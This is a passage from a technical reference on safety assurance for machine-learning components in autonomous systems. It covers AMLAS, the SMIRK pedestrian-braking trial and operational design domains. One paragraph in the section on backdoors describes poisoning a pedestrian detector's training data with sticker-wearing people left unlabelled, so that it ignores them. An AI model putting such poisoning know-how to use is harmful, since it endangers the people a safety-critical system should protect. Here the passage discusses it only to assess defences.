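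The survey closes with the remark that none of the successful applications of machine learning was safety-critical. This is no longer true. In *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) describe a decision-support system for prostate cancer diagnosis already in clinical use. They also note that failures of machine learning have caused accidents and, in some cases, deaths.

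### Whether the stages add up to a safe component

A detector could be unsafe even if its team demonstrated all 14 properties. All four stages depend on the same description of the operating conditions, so their evidence is less independent than it appears. If that description omits the people who sit on the kerb outside the pubs on summer evenings, the data can look complete, the tests can cover every listed condition and the monitors can check for fog and darkness, while the detector misses everyone on the kerb.

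The stages also provide different kinds of evidence. Good data make a good detector more likely, but only tests and proofs show what the trained detector does. Ashmore and colleagues offer no way to weigh these kinds of evidence against each other, so an assessor cannot tell whether excellent records of data collection make up for limited testing.

The desiderata also set no thresholds. They are the same whether a failure would kill someone or only delay the passengers, and they have no equivalent of the integrity levels in conventional standards. The survey explicitly excludes assurance of the overall system, so it does not cover whether the shuttle can brake to a stop within the distance at which the detector finds people.

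Conventional practice has some of the same weaknesses, as Holloway and Graydon found in DO-178C. Ashmore and colleagues did not claim their desiderata were sufficient, and their list is more useful for finding reasons to reject a component than to accept one. For example, an assessor who learns that the training images came from the wrong camera height has a good reason to doubt the detector, whatever its score.

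### AMLAS: from lifecycle to safety case

The York group turned the survey into a method called AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems). Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) published the first version as *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*. The method has six stages, including two new ones before data management that connect the component with the hazards of the whole system. Each stage ends with a safety-case pattern, a reusable argument with blanks for the details of a particular component. The patterns use Goal Structuring Notation, a type of diagram that links claims to the reasoning, context, assumptions and evidence behind them.

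Paterson and colleagues illustrate the method with a component that detects stop signs for a self-driving car.

**Scoping.** The team first decides what the component must do, without mentioning machine learning. It estimates how many missed signs per 1,000 miles would be acceptable, how many signs the car will pass, how many video frames will show each sign, and the car's stopping distance. In the example, the component must therefore detect a stop sign in 95 per cent of frames within 80 metres, report a non-existent sign in fewer than 1 per cent of frames, and place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position. The pattern records an assumption that the system's safety engineers have identified the right requirements.

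Successive frames are nearly identical, so a branch that hides a sign in one will probably hide it in the next. The component is therefore likely to miss a sign three times in a row more often than once in 8,000 attempts, the rate that the 95 per cent figure would imply if frames were independent. If testers pool all the frames, a detector that misses one sign in twenty in every frame can also score 95 per cent.

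**Requirements.** The team then translates these into terms that machine-learning engineers can use. For a pedestrian crossing, Hawkins and colleagues turn "in their correct position" into a limit on the detector's box, which may be at most 10 per cent larger in any dimension than the smallest box containing the whole pedestrian. The stop-sign example requires a mean average precision of at least 0.90, including in specified ranges of rain, fog, glare, lighting, obstruction and damage to the sign. This score combines how many signs the detector finds, how many of its detections are correct and how well its boxes fit.

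It is hard to show that 0.90 is enough. Paterson and colleagues propose to show that a box which fits too poorly to meet the score requirement also violates the position requirement. But the safety argument depends on the reverse, that a detector which meets the score requirement will also place signs correctly. An average cannot easily guarantee this, because good boxes can offset a few dangerous ones.

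**Data.** In this stage, the team turns each of the survey's four data desiderata into requirements. One is that the data represent every viable combination of the conditions listed for robustness. Those conditions have up to 1,728 combinations, not counting different kinds of sign. The example's images come from Germany, so the team removes signs that do not exist in Britain. It also adds synthetic images because it has too few images of heavy rain. The developers use one data set for training and another for internal tests, and a third is kept separate for verification.

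**Learning.** The developers record and justify their choices in a log. Here they choose YOLO, a widely used object detector, and start from a network already trained for an autonomous truck. They train many candidates and select one with a good balance between missed signs and false reports.

**Verification.** The verification data should contain a disproportionate number of realistic but difficult cases, such as partly hidden signs in fog and low light. They need not be balanced or complete. The team also adds increasing amounts of artificial fog until the detector fails, which happens at a level of 0.5 in an illustrative graph. To use that result in a safety case, someone must relate the 0.5 to a visibility in metres and show that the car will not drive in thicker fog.

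**Deployment.** The team repeats the verification tests on the car's computer because it uses a lighter software library that stores the parameters less precisely. The team then monitors the component and checks whether the original hazard analysis still holds. Deploying the prostate cancer system revealed a hazard that the designers had not identified. The system could correctly classify a sample as cancerous but mark too little of the tissue on its map.

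AMLAS therefore bases thresholds on the system's hazards, which the survey did not do. It does not provide the threshold values or a way to weigh pieces of evidence against each other. Hawkins and colleagues warn users not to apply it without other standards that cover the wider system. The York group has since addressed the wider system in a separate framework, which *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes as a whole-system approach.

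### An independent trial on a pedestrian detector

In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) describe what they believed was the first comprehensive use of AMLAS by people other than its developers. They applied it to SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency braking system that runs only in a driving simulator. When SMIRK's radar detects an object on a collision course, a neural network checks the camera image for a pedestrian. A second network rejects detections that look unlike the training data. The simulated car drives on country roads and meets one object at a time, but the safety case was still large because AMLAS calls for 34 separate items of evidence.

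Engineers who had not developed the detector tested it on 208,884 simulated images:

| Requirement | Detector alone | Detector with filter |
|---|---|---|
| Correct detection in at least 93% of images, within 80 m | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Missed pedestrian in at most 7% of images, within 50 m | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| At most 0.1 false detections per 100 images, within 80 m | 0.21 | 0.015 |
| At most 3% of five-frame windows with two or more misses, within 80 m | 0.13% | 2.3% |

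The detector failed the third requirement without the filter and met all four with it. Within 80 metres, the filter reduced false detections from 330 to 23, but it also rejected real people, increasing missed pedestrians from 210 to 2,972. All 2,762 additional misses occurred within 50 metres, and 2,546 of them were images of men. With the filter, the system missed 3.8 per cent of images of men and 0.1 per cent of images of women. The system still met the requirements because the limits applied to pedestrians as a whole.

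The team then ran 25 scenarios with a pedestrian on a collision course. The car began to brake in every scenario, which was the criterion for passing, but in two of them it still hit the pedestrian. In one of these, the pedestrian started 20 metres away and ran towards a car travelling at 16 metres per second, which had hardly slowed before the collision. The detector had recognised the person at the first opportunity, so evidence about the detector alone could not have shown that the car would stop in time.

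Paterson and colleagues welcome this trial as independent evidence. They also cite applications to a wildfire alert system and to the AI Clinician, which recommends treatment for sepsis. The sepsis team had difficulty defining the scope and safety requirements, and clinicians had to work out with the engineers which treatments would be unsafe. Paterson and colleagues describe the published studies as some evidence that people can apply AMLAS, a weaker claim than saying it makes components safer. They are still evaluating how well AMLAS works.

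*A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) criticises AMLAS for concentrating on development, saying too little about systems that continue to learn in service, and lacking software tools to manage the evidence. In *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*, Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025) note that AMLAS does not directly fit reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. The program produces much of its data as it acts, so their adaptation replaces fixed data sets with plans for training, testing and verification. The AI Clinician also uses reinforcement learning, which suggests that parts of AMLAS can be useful even where the whole method does not fit. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026) finds existing safety-case work less applicable to newer driving models that combine camera images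 with instructions in words.

### Synthetic data, backdoors and interpretability since 2019

One of the survey's open challenges was how to show that synthetic data represent the real world and not the quirks of a simulator. A simulated scene contains only what somebody puts in it, so the SMIRK team added spheres, cubes, cones and pyramids to test for false alarms. But a real town has statues, shop mannequins and life-size posters of people. Borg and colleagues concluded that it was still unclear how to specify requirements for such negative examples. They expected the data and deployment stages to change most in a real vehicle.

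By 2025 the York methods had made the realism of synthetic data an explicit part of the argument, but they had no standard way to measure it. Paterson and colleagues require the team to consider the gap between its samples and the real environment, and they list how to justify data properties from a safety perspective as an open question. Imrie and colleagues apply the same properties to the simulator, which must reproduce real dynamics, cover the operating environment and provide inputs like those of the deployed system. They accept that a model may need further training on the physical machine. The shuttle's engineers could compare the detector's results on synthetic and real images of heavy rain, but engineers usually make synthetic images because they have too few real ones.

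A backdoor is a hidden rule that an attacker plants in a model, often through its training data. For the shuttle, an attacker might add pictures of people wearing a particular yellow sticker and leave out the boxes around those people. The detector could then learn to ignore anyone with that sticker. It would still score 97 per cent on verification images that contained no stickers. Ashmore and colleagues called detecting backdoors an open challenge and recommended using trustworthy data sources and protecting the data in transit.

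The 2025 version of AMLAS includes no specific check for backdoors, but its example includes a random inspection of labels, which might find one by chance. If 100 images in 100,000 carried the trigger, a random sample of 1,000 would have about a 63 per cent chance of including at least one, and the inspector could easily mistake it for an ordinary labelling error. Reusing a network from a truck adds another risk, because inspecting the new images gives no information about the old ones. Borg and colleagues avoided that risk by generating their own images and training the detector from scratch, although they left deliberate attacks out of their safety case. Protection against backdoors in these methods still depends on knowing where the data and the model came from, rather than on a test that could show a finished detector to be free of them.

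A global explanation of the network might reveal the rule about the sticker. In 2019 Ashmore and colleagues knew of no global method that gave people useful insight into a complex model, and no systematic way to infer its general behaviour from explanations of single decisions. The 2025 AMLAS patterns do not require such an explanation. They support the choice of model with development records and test results, so a team can complete the safety case without understanding how the network reaches its outputs. Imrie and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the policies deep reinforcement learning produces are difficult to understand or justify, and that methods for explaining them are an active area of research. SMIRK's detector does not explain its outputs either. Its developers chose simple performance measures so that an assessor could at least understand the safety case.

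## The operational design domain: definition, boundaries and limits

At every stage of the lifecycle, the shuttle's engineers rely on a description of the conditions in which the detector will operate. Makers of automated vehicles call this an operational design domain (ODD). Engineers who work on aircraft, trains, ships and farm machines have borrowed the term, though not always with the same meaning.

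### The SAE definition

The usual starting point is SAE's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), known as J3016. It defines an ODD as the operating conditions under which a driving automation system, or a feature of one, is "specifically designed to function". These conditions include limits on environment, geography and time of day, and the required presence or absence of certain kinds of traffic or road.

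The definition applies to one system or feature at a time, so a car with a motorway pilot and a parking assistant has two ODDs. The word "designed" means that the ODD describes the conditions the engineers intended the system to handle, and they still need evidence that it can handle them. The shuttle might work well in a light snowfall that its ODD excludes, or miss a pedestrian in conditions that its ODD includes. "Presence or absence" means that an ODD can require some things to be present, such as the painted lines a lane-keeping feature may need, and others to be absent, such as pedestrians on the road for a motorway feature.

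J3016 introduces its list of conditions with "including, but not limited to", so the list is open-ended. Heyn et al. (2022) object in *Setting AI in context* that this leaves much room for interpretation about what an ODD consists of and how to argue that it is complete. Two teams could follow J3016 and still write very different ODDs for the same shuttle, one five lines long and the other 500 pages.

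J3016 also sorts driving automation into six levels. Level 0 has no automation and therefore no ODD. At Level 4, which includes the shuttle, the vehicle drives itself, but only in a predefined environment. At Level 5 its ODD is unlimited.

### Neighbouring terms

Engineers often confuse the ODD with four related things:

| Term | What it describes | Example for the shuttle |
|---|---|---|
| Operational design domain | The conditions the engineers designed for | Daylight or dusk, with rain up to 4 mm an hour |
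| Operational domain | The conditions the system will meet in use, foreseen or not | All of the above, plus a foggy morning in March and a burst water main |
| Concept of operations | Who uses the system, what for, and who does which task | Passengers board at six stops while a remote operator watches four shuttles |
| Scenario | A sequence of events in particular conditions | A child runs out from behind a parked van at dusk |
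| List of places | Where the vehicle may go | The streets on the route |

*Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles* (2024) defines the first two terms mathematically. It represents conditions as a tuple, a list with one value for each attribute. With rain, light and speed as the attributes, the shuttle's conditions at one moment might be (2 mm an hour, 800 lux, 9 km an hour). The paper calls this tuple the current operational domain. An operational domain is a set of such tuples. If the engineers also write the ODD as a set of tuples, the shuttle is inside the ODD whenever its current tuple belongs to that set.

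A tuple gives the ODD values at one moment, but a scenario unfolds over time. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026) describes a scenario as a series of snapshots called scenes, each with its own set of ODD values. Thousands of different scenarios can therefore take place within one ODD. A list of places is too coarse to define an ODD, because the same street can be inside the ODD at noon and outside it at midnight.

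### EASA's two domains

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) uses the terms differently. Its March 2024 concept paper on machine learning uses "operational domain" for the whole system and "operational design domain" for the AI/ML constituent, the part that contains the model and the software closest to it.

Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*, warn that a car maker's ODD serves much the same purpose as EASA's operational domain, while EASA's ODD is a different concept. EASA's operational domain is also narrower than the one in the table above, because it contains only conditions that the designers intended the system to handle. The wording differs again in rail, where, according to *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the German specification DIN DKE SPEC 99004 treats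 an ODD as an operational domain for which engineers specifically designed an AI system.

EASA separates the two levels because a description that suits a whole aircraft has too little detail to guide the collection of training data. The ODD of the learned constituent therefore adds parameters such as the camera image's brightness, contrast and blur from vibration. Applicants must trace each parameter to its counterpart at system level where one exists. On the shuttle, "rain up to 4 mm an hour" might become a limit on the share of the camera's view that water drops may cover.

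EASA expects that the constituent's range will sometimes be narrower than the system's, because the model performs well enough in only part of the system's domain. If the shuttle runs at dusk but the detector's ODD covers only daylight, something else, such as a laser scanner, has to detect pedestrians then. In exceptional cases the constituent's range can be wider, to improve the model's performance.

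Tracing parameters between levels is difficult. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) observes that system-level boundaries do not always match the boundaries that matter in the data. Drizzle at noon and a greasy windscreen can reduce an image's contrast by the same amount, but a boundary defined by weather would cover only the drizzle.

EASA (2026) released a proposed third issue of the concept paper in June and accepted comments until 12 August. The draft extends the guidance to more types of AI and to systems that operate without a person present. It keeps both domains, according to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog summary of the draft's opening chapters.

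### How engineers write an ODD

Most teams start from a published taxonomy, which is a tree of attributes. The British specification BSI PAS 1883 (2020) and the international standard ISO 34503 (2023) both have three main branches. Scenery covers the fixed surroundings, including road types, junctions, surfaces and roadworks. Environmental conditions include weather, light and smoke or dust. Dynamic elements are the surrounding traffic and the vehicle itself. AVSC, an industry consortium, offers a similar list of variables that makers of driverless fleets can use to describe an ODD to public agencies. Werner (2025), in *Ensuring the Trustworthy Development of AI-Based Applications*, turned ISO 34503 into a tabular format for aviation.

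The engineers then give each attribute a range or a list of permitted values. Separate ranges are rarely enough, because the acceptable value of one attribute often depends on another. Christensen, Köster and colleagues call the attributes and ranges the taxonomy and the relations between them the ontology. Their example is a car's minimum turning radius, which depends on its speed. They consider some relations almost impossible to define in advance, particularly those involving weather. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) likewise argues that a complex ODD needs more general structures than trees.

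A short ODD for the shuttle might look like this. The last column gives the number of bands the testers divide each attribute into.

| Branch | Attribute | Permitted values | Bands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenery | Place | Mapped town-centre route: straight street, junction, marked crossing or shared square | 4 |
| Scenery | Road surface | Dry or wet | 2 |
| Environment | Light | Full daylight, low sun, or dusk with the street lamps on | 3 |
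| Environment | Rain | None, up to 1 mm an hour, or 1 to 4 mm an hour | 3 |
| Moving objects | People within 30 metres | None, 1 to 10, or 11 to 40 | 3 |
| Moving objects | Motor traffic, up to 30 km an hour | None, flowing or queuing | 3 |
| Moving objects | Shuttle speed | Up to 5, 5 to 10, or 10 to 15 km an hour | 3 |

The shuttle keeps to 10 km an hour at dusk or when rain exceeds 1 mm an hour, and does not run when both conditions apply. The engineers also exclude from the operating domain snow, ice, standing water, visibility below 100 metres, market days, and any junction where a police officer is directing traffic.

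### How fast the combinations multiply

If attribute i has kᵢ bands, the number of combinations is k₁ × k₂ × … × kₙ. For the shuttle, that is 4 × 2 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3, or 1,944. Adding one more attribute with three bands, such as the amount of dirt on the windscreen, would raise it to 5,832. Splitting every band in two instead would multiply 1,944 by 128, giving 248,832.

Rain wets the road, so the testers can drop the combinations with rain and a dry surface. This rule and the two above leave 1,008 combinations. A team could collect images for all of them, although "low sun" and "11 to 40 people" each cover very different scenes.

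A German Aerospace Center study, *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026), applies the same process with finer bands to VerticalCAS, a collision-avoidance system that advises pilots to climb or descend. The study divides the system's five variables into 100, 32, 32, 60 and 9 bands, giving 55,296,000 combinations. Holding the other aircraft in level flight and ignoring the previous advisory reduces this to 192,000.

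They then removed encounters that could not end in a collision. The aircraft's vertical speed is at most 3,200 feet a minute, or about 53 feet a second, and a near miss means a vertical separation of 100 feet or less. With τ seconds left before the aircraft are closest, only height differences up to this limit matter:

h_max(τ) = min(1,500, 100 + 53.3 × τ) feet

The limit is 633 feet with ten seconds left and reaches 1,500 feet, the edge of the ODD, at about 26 seconds. Stefani and colleagues also excluded encounters in which the aircraft were already moving apart vertically, which left 76,416 combinations. Their existing simulation data had 1.97 million rows but covered only 2,001 of these combinations, or 2.62 per cent. They had not designed those simulations for coverage, and their method lists the missing combinations for new simulations to cover.

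Stefani and colleagues say that their constraints discard no combination relevant to safety. This is convincing for the height limit, which follows from the aircraft's maximum speed, but less so for excluding aircraft that are moving apart, because a wrong advisory could send one back towards the other. The largest reduction, from 55 million combinations to 192,000, also assumes that the intruder never climbs or descends. They acknowledge that their method counts a combination as covered if it contains a single data point, and that coverage shows only that somebody tested the region, not that the model behaved correctly there.

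### What an ODD does in a safety argument

An ODD limits what the engineers have to show. The team can try to show that the detector finds at least 99.9 per cent of people within 30 metres in the conditions of the shuttle's ODD, whereas nobody could show that it finds pedestrians in all circumstances. As with the wheelchair users, an average could hide a complete failure in one of the 1,008 combinations, so the team may also need a minimum rate for each.

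The team also uses the ODD to decide what data to collect and which tests to run. According to *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (2026), EASA expects the data to be complete and also representative, meaning that they should follow the distribution the ODD prescribes. A month of ordinary recordings from the shuttle might be representative of that month but contain no wet evening with a crowded square, while a set with 50 images of every combination of conditions would be complete but not representative. The team needs both kinds of evidence, and probably a separate data set for each.

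*When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* reports that EASA, in its 2026 draft, calls the two domains a "proxy" for traceability. An inspector who cannot trace the detector's output to a requirement can at least check that the shuttle was in conditions its makers had declared and tested. This check is much weaker than traceability, because the detector's output may still be wrong inside the ODD.

Regulators nevertheless rely on the boundary. In *EASA's Approach to Artificial Intelligence in Aviation*, written for a conference, EASA (2026) asks for evidence that a system works safely and reliably within its "declared operational domain". It also suggests that authorities ask applicants what the system should not be used for.

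### Leaving the domain

An ODD protects people only if the vehicle responds when conditions move outside it. SAE (2016), an earlier edition of J3016, calls this response the fallback. After a relevant failure or an exit from the ODD, the user or the automated system must either continue driving or bring the vehicle to a minimal risk condition, a stable state such as a stop in a safe place. A Level 3 car may prompt the person in the driving seat to take over. The shuttle has no driving seat, so it must reach a minimal risk condition by itself.

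SAE treats driving and fallback as separate functions, since a system that can do one cannot necessarily do the other. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) applies the SAE definition to remotely driven vehicles and bases the domain on the vehicle's ability to carry out a minimal risk manoeuvre. By the same reasoning, a street where the shuttle has nowhere safe to stop is a poor candidate for its ODD, even if the detector works well there.

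If a shower passes the limit of 4 mm an hour while the shuttle is between stops, braking at once might leave the shuttle across a junction, in the path of an ambulance. If the lay-bys are 250 metres apart, it may have to drive for another 90 seconds at 10 km an hour to reach one, in rain that is still getting heavier. The detector has to find pedestrians throughout that time, so the detector's ODD should extend well beyond the shuttle's, perhaps to 20 mm an hour. This is a practical reason to use EASA's option of a wider range for the learned constituent.

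If rainfall hovers around the limit, the shuttle could stop and start every few minutes. To prevent this, the engineers can set a lower threshold for resuming, such as rainfall below 3 mm an hour for ten minutes. They should also avoid boundaries that the shuttle would cross too suddenly to respond. If the route includes a dark underpass, they need to either include it in the ODD and test the shuttle there, or choose another route.

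Werner and colleagues want the concept of operations to include scenarios in which the system is outside its designed conditions. For the shuttle, these scenarios would cover what the remote operator does about the passengers, who may have to wait in a lay-by for an hour while the storm passes.

### Conditions that nobody listed or that no sensor can measure

In December the council hangs strings of lights over the main street. The shuttle's ODD has no attribute for these lights, so a wet evening has the same attribute values with or without them and counts as inside the ODD either way. If reflections from the lights hide a pedestrian from the detector, the detector has failed inside the ODD.

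The engineers could add a rule that anything unlisted is outside the ODD, but the shuttle could not apply it, because none of its software checks for the lights. After an accident, the rule would mainly help the manufacturer, who could argue that the ODD never included the lights.

*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* accepts that nobody can list every driving situation, and notes that testers of conventional systems have the same difficulty. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* points out that engineers often choose machine learning because they cannot specify the operational domain well, yet must then specify it for the safety argument. They can partly do so, because rain and daylight are much easier to define than the pixels of a pedestrian. But until they test a pedestrian detector, they can only guess which conditions affect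 it.

Christensen, Köster and colleagues derive the ODD from recorded data instead of writing it by hand. Each recorded set of conditions xᵢ receives an affinity function αᵢ, which equals 1 at that point and falls towards 0 with distance. The combined affinity of new conditions x is

α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) × (1 − α₂(x)) × … × (1 − α_N(x))

Conditions with affinities of 0.5 and 0.4 to two recorded points, and none to the others, score 1 − 0.5 × 0.6, or 0.7. They count as inside the ODD if this score exceeds a calibrated threshold. Known examples from outside the domain shrink the affinity functions near them. The method can capture relations between attributes that an expert would miss, and its developers tested it on synthetic data and an aviation case. It uses only recorded parameters, so it would not help with the Christmas lights. The detector may also have learned features from its images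 that do not follow any of these attributes.

Some listed conditions are hard to sense. The shuttle's ODD excludes ice, but a thin layer looks like wet tarmac on camera. The engineers could require an air temperature above 4 °C instead, but that would cancel service on many safe winter mornings, and the shuttle could still encounter ice in a shaded yard that froze overnight. People can enforce other exclusions. A dispatcher can check a calendar and keep the shuttle in its depot on market days, while a runtime monitor has to detect fog. For each attribute, the safety case should identify who or what checks it, and how quickly.

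### When the boundary hides the failures

A team can always improve its results by shrinking the ODD. If the detector misses several people in dark coats at dusk, the engineers could stop running the shuttle at dusk. That would be a real restriction, because a clock and a light sensor can enforce it. Excluding freeways from a robotaxi service is the same kind of change, because the company can keep its cars off them.

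Developers can legitimately exclude a condition from the operational design domain (ODD) only if the operator or the vehicle can recognise that condition without relying on the component that fails in it. Suppose a shuttle's detector fails to recognise people in dark coats. If the developers excluded those people from the ODD, the measured detection rate would rise, but the people would still be in the street, and the shuttle could not stop for them because its detector would still miss them.

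The overall risk includes whatever happens outside the boundary:

P(harm) = P(harm | inside) × P(inside) + P(harm | outside) × P(outside)

Suppose dangerous failures occur once in a million hours inside the ODD and once in a thousand hours outside it, and the shuttle spends 1 per cent of its running time outside. Overall, there are about 11 failures in a million hours, ten of them outside the ODD. Narrowing the ODD can reduce the failures inside it while increasing those outside. An assessor who sees only the results from inside the ODD would approve a shuttle whose actual failure rate is 11 times the rate in those results.

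EASA's separation of system and constituent creates a similar loophole. A supplier can narrow the detector's ODD until the detector passes, leaving the shuttle's makers to handle the excluded conditions. If their safety case does not assign those conditions to another component or remove them from the shuttle's own domain, nobody is responsible for them.

### ODDs for general-purpose models

The shuttle's detector performs one task, whereas general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, can draft contracts, write software and answer medical questions. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) proposes that these models should have ODDs too. The paper is dated March 2023 and appeared on a public preprint server in June 2026.

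Khlaaf argues that the lack of a defined operational envelope has made evaluating the risk and safety of general-purpose models "intractable", because they have too many applications and therefore too many risks. She compares this with aviation, where authorities certify a particular aircraft design and have no procedure for certifying a generic vehicle. In her view, a model intended for several domains needs a separate risk assessment for each intended use. A bias in the training data that slightly distorts an advertisement could lead to a missed tumour in a skin cancer classifier.

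Her taxonomy has five categories: the application, the users and other people involved, the way a hazard arises (the "vector"), legally protected characteristics such as race and disability, and the organisation's assets. Assessors fix an application and then work through the other categories, looking for hazards that arise when the categories interact. They rate each hazard by severity and probability.

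This differs considerably from the shuttle's ODD. Race and monetary assets are not conditions that a model can leave, and Khlaaf gives no ranges or fallback for them. Her taxonomy works more like the guidewords that brake engineers use to find malfunctions than like a boundary. It is also large, since the main entries in her sample lists make roughly 100,000 combinations, or about 6,000 once an assessor has chosen one application. The framework makes risks easier to identify, but assessors cannot yet use it to measure them because she leaves the estimation of probabilities to future research.

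However, developers sell these models for open-ended use, and much of the models' commercial value depends on it. An ODD of "any lawful task in any language" would be the equivalent of Level 5 and would put no limit on the claim. A narrow ODD would describe a different product from the one on sale. Users also change the subject without notice. Someone can ask for a soup recipe and then for a child's dose of paracetamol, which is outside a cookery domain. People who deliberately misuse a model will ignore its declared domain.

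One answer is to write the ODD for each application instead of for the model. A hospital, for example, can specify which staff may use a chatbot and for which questions. Khlaaf intends her method partly for organisations that use AI systems they did not develop. Similarly, *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) suggests that testers might first have to specify a bounded mission and behaviour for an AI agent in the field. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, EASA's 2026 draft allows large language models, with strict limits on how critical their function may be, but treats artificial general intelligence as impossible to certify at present.

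*Operational Assurance for LLM-Based Systems under Governance Opacity* (2026) separates severity from risk. Testers can use benchmarks and adversarial prompts to find severe problems in a model without knowing where anyone will use it. They can find, for example, that it sometimes invents drug doses. So not everything that developers want to know about a model before it has an application is "intractable". But the risk depends on whether a pharmacist checks the answer or a parent acts on it, so Khlaaf is right that somebody has to define the use to assess it.

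An operating domain is harder to enforce for a chatbot than for a vehicle. A shuttle's operator can keep it in the depot when fog is forecast. A company that deploys a recipe chatbot has to recognise from the wording that a question about paracetamol is outside its domain, and will probably use another learned model to do so.

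## The domain engineers describe and the domain the model has learned

The shuttle's ODD allows dusk, rain up to 4 mm an hour and as many as 40 people near the vehicle. The pedestrian detector receives brightness values and has no input for any of these conditions. Its abilities depend on the images in its training data, so the conditions in which it works can differ from the ones the engineers wrote down. The engineers have to find out by experiment where it works.

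### From weather to pixels

One line of the ODD, such as "dusk, light rain, junction, 1 to 10 people", matches an enormous number of images. Doubling the camera's exposure time changes almost every brightness value, but the line still applies. Removing the only person in the scene makes the line false, yet can change far fewer pixels. If the lens covers 60 degrees across 256 pixels, an adult 30 metres away is about 14 pixels tall and 4 wide, so removing that person may change fewer than 60 of the image's 65,536 pixels.

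*Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) separates the distribution of operating conditions, which people describe by weather, road features and traffic, from the distribution of data that each sensor produces under those conditions. A camera and a laser scanner on the same shuttle share an ODD but produce different data. The sensor data change when the conditions change, but they can also change while the conditions stay the same. For example, fitting a camera with a wider lens changes every image without changing the ODD.

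Some teams describe the domain partly by image properties. In a railway example from *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, experts set limits on image brightness, rotation (30 degrees either way) and how far the photographed part may shift (5 millimetres). A simple program can check limits such as brightness before the model runs. This approach suits a fixed camera pointed at a known object. On a street, two images with the same brightness and camera angle can differ in whether they contain a pedestrian, which is what the detector must determine.

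### Four sets of inputs

An ODD also covers only some of the reasons why a detector might receive a difficult image. Ashmore and colleagues define four spaces of inputs:

| Space | What it contains | Example for the shuttle |
|---|---|---|
| Input domain | Every input the model can accept | Any grid of 256 by 256 brightness values, including static |
| Operational domain | Inputs the model may receive in its intended conditions | A wet street, seen past a fly on the lens |
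| Failure domain | Inputs the model may receive when something else in the system fails | The same street through a cracked lens |
| Adversarial domain | Inputs the model may receive during an attack | A person in a jacket whose pattern hides them from the detector |

The last three are parts of the input domain. "Operational domain" is narrower here than elsewhere in this reference because it covers only intended conditions.

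The fly on the lens and the crack in it may spoil an image in much the same way, but Ashmore and colleagues put them in different spaces because the fly comes from the environment and the crack is a state of the system. The distinction affects how engineers collect evidence. Enough summer driving will produce images with flies on the lens but few taken through cracked lenses, so the engineers have to work through the shuttle's design and list the failures that could affect the picture. Some of these may never reach the detector, for example if the camera shuts down when it fails a self-test. The engineers will probably have to simulate the rest, and Ashmore and colleagues found no verifiable way to do so.

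Testers can attack a network with malformed values and the known methods of fooling it, but these tests don't cover methods that have yet to be invented.

A shuttle with a cracked lens on a dry afternoon still meets every condition in the example ODD, so its safety case needs evidence about failures and attacks as well as weather and traffic.

### Inside the ODD and inside the training distribution

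Machine-learning researchers draw their boundary around the data. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) describes the common practice of calling an input "in-distribution" if it comes from the same distribution as the training set. Researchers assume that a network should do well on such inputs and badly on others. The ODD makes a different distinction, so all four combinations occur:

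| | Resembles the training images | Differs from the training images |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the ODD | A man crosses the main street on a dry afternoon | A woman carries a large mirror across the same street |
| Outside the ODD | A police officer directs traffic at a junction the engineers often photographed | Snow covers the street and half the lens |

The police officer is a familiar image, so the detector will probably find the officer easily. But the shuttle still cannot follow hand signals, which is why the engineers excluded that situation. The woman with the mirror is more worrying. Like the Christmas lights, the mirror leaves every listed condition within its limits, and the detector may never have been trained on an image in which a reflection of the street replaced half of a pedestrian.

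A model may fail even within its operational design domain (ODD). In *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025) represent the ODD as a region of the real world and the model as an imperfect approximation of that region. They illustrate the gaps between the two with a traffic-sign detector for European cars. A Chinese sign is outside the ODD. A rare European sign that appears in only a few training images is inside the ODD, but the model may not have learned it. The model may also fail to learn a sign because its developers chose the training settings that gave the best overall score. More images would help with the rare sign, but the last problem may require a change in training.

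Hodge and colleagues count both of these gaps as out of distribution, although the second can occur where there are plenty of training images. Their usage is broader than usual, so a safety case should state which meaning it adopts. The boundary of the distribution is also less definite than that of an ODD. Rain of 4.1 mm an hour is outside the shuttle's ODD, but an image is only more or less typical of the training data, and somebody has to decide how atypical it must be to count as out of distribution.

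### Ryan and McDermid's case for probing the model

Engineers have good reasons for describing operating conditions in human terms. They can design a pump to work between two temperatures, and a thermometer shows when the pump is outside that range. A human operator also understands the surroundings much as the designers did. In *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?* (2024), Ryan and McDermid argued that this reasoning does not hold for autonomous systems that use machine learning, because the model does not understand its context and its domain consists of arrays of numbers. Engineers who rely too heavily on a human-centred domain to plan their tests will miss safety problems and become falsely confident.

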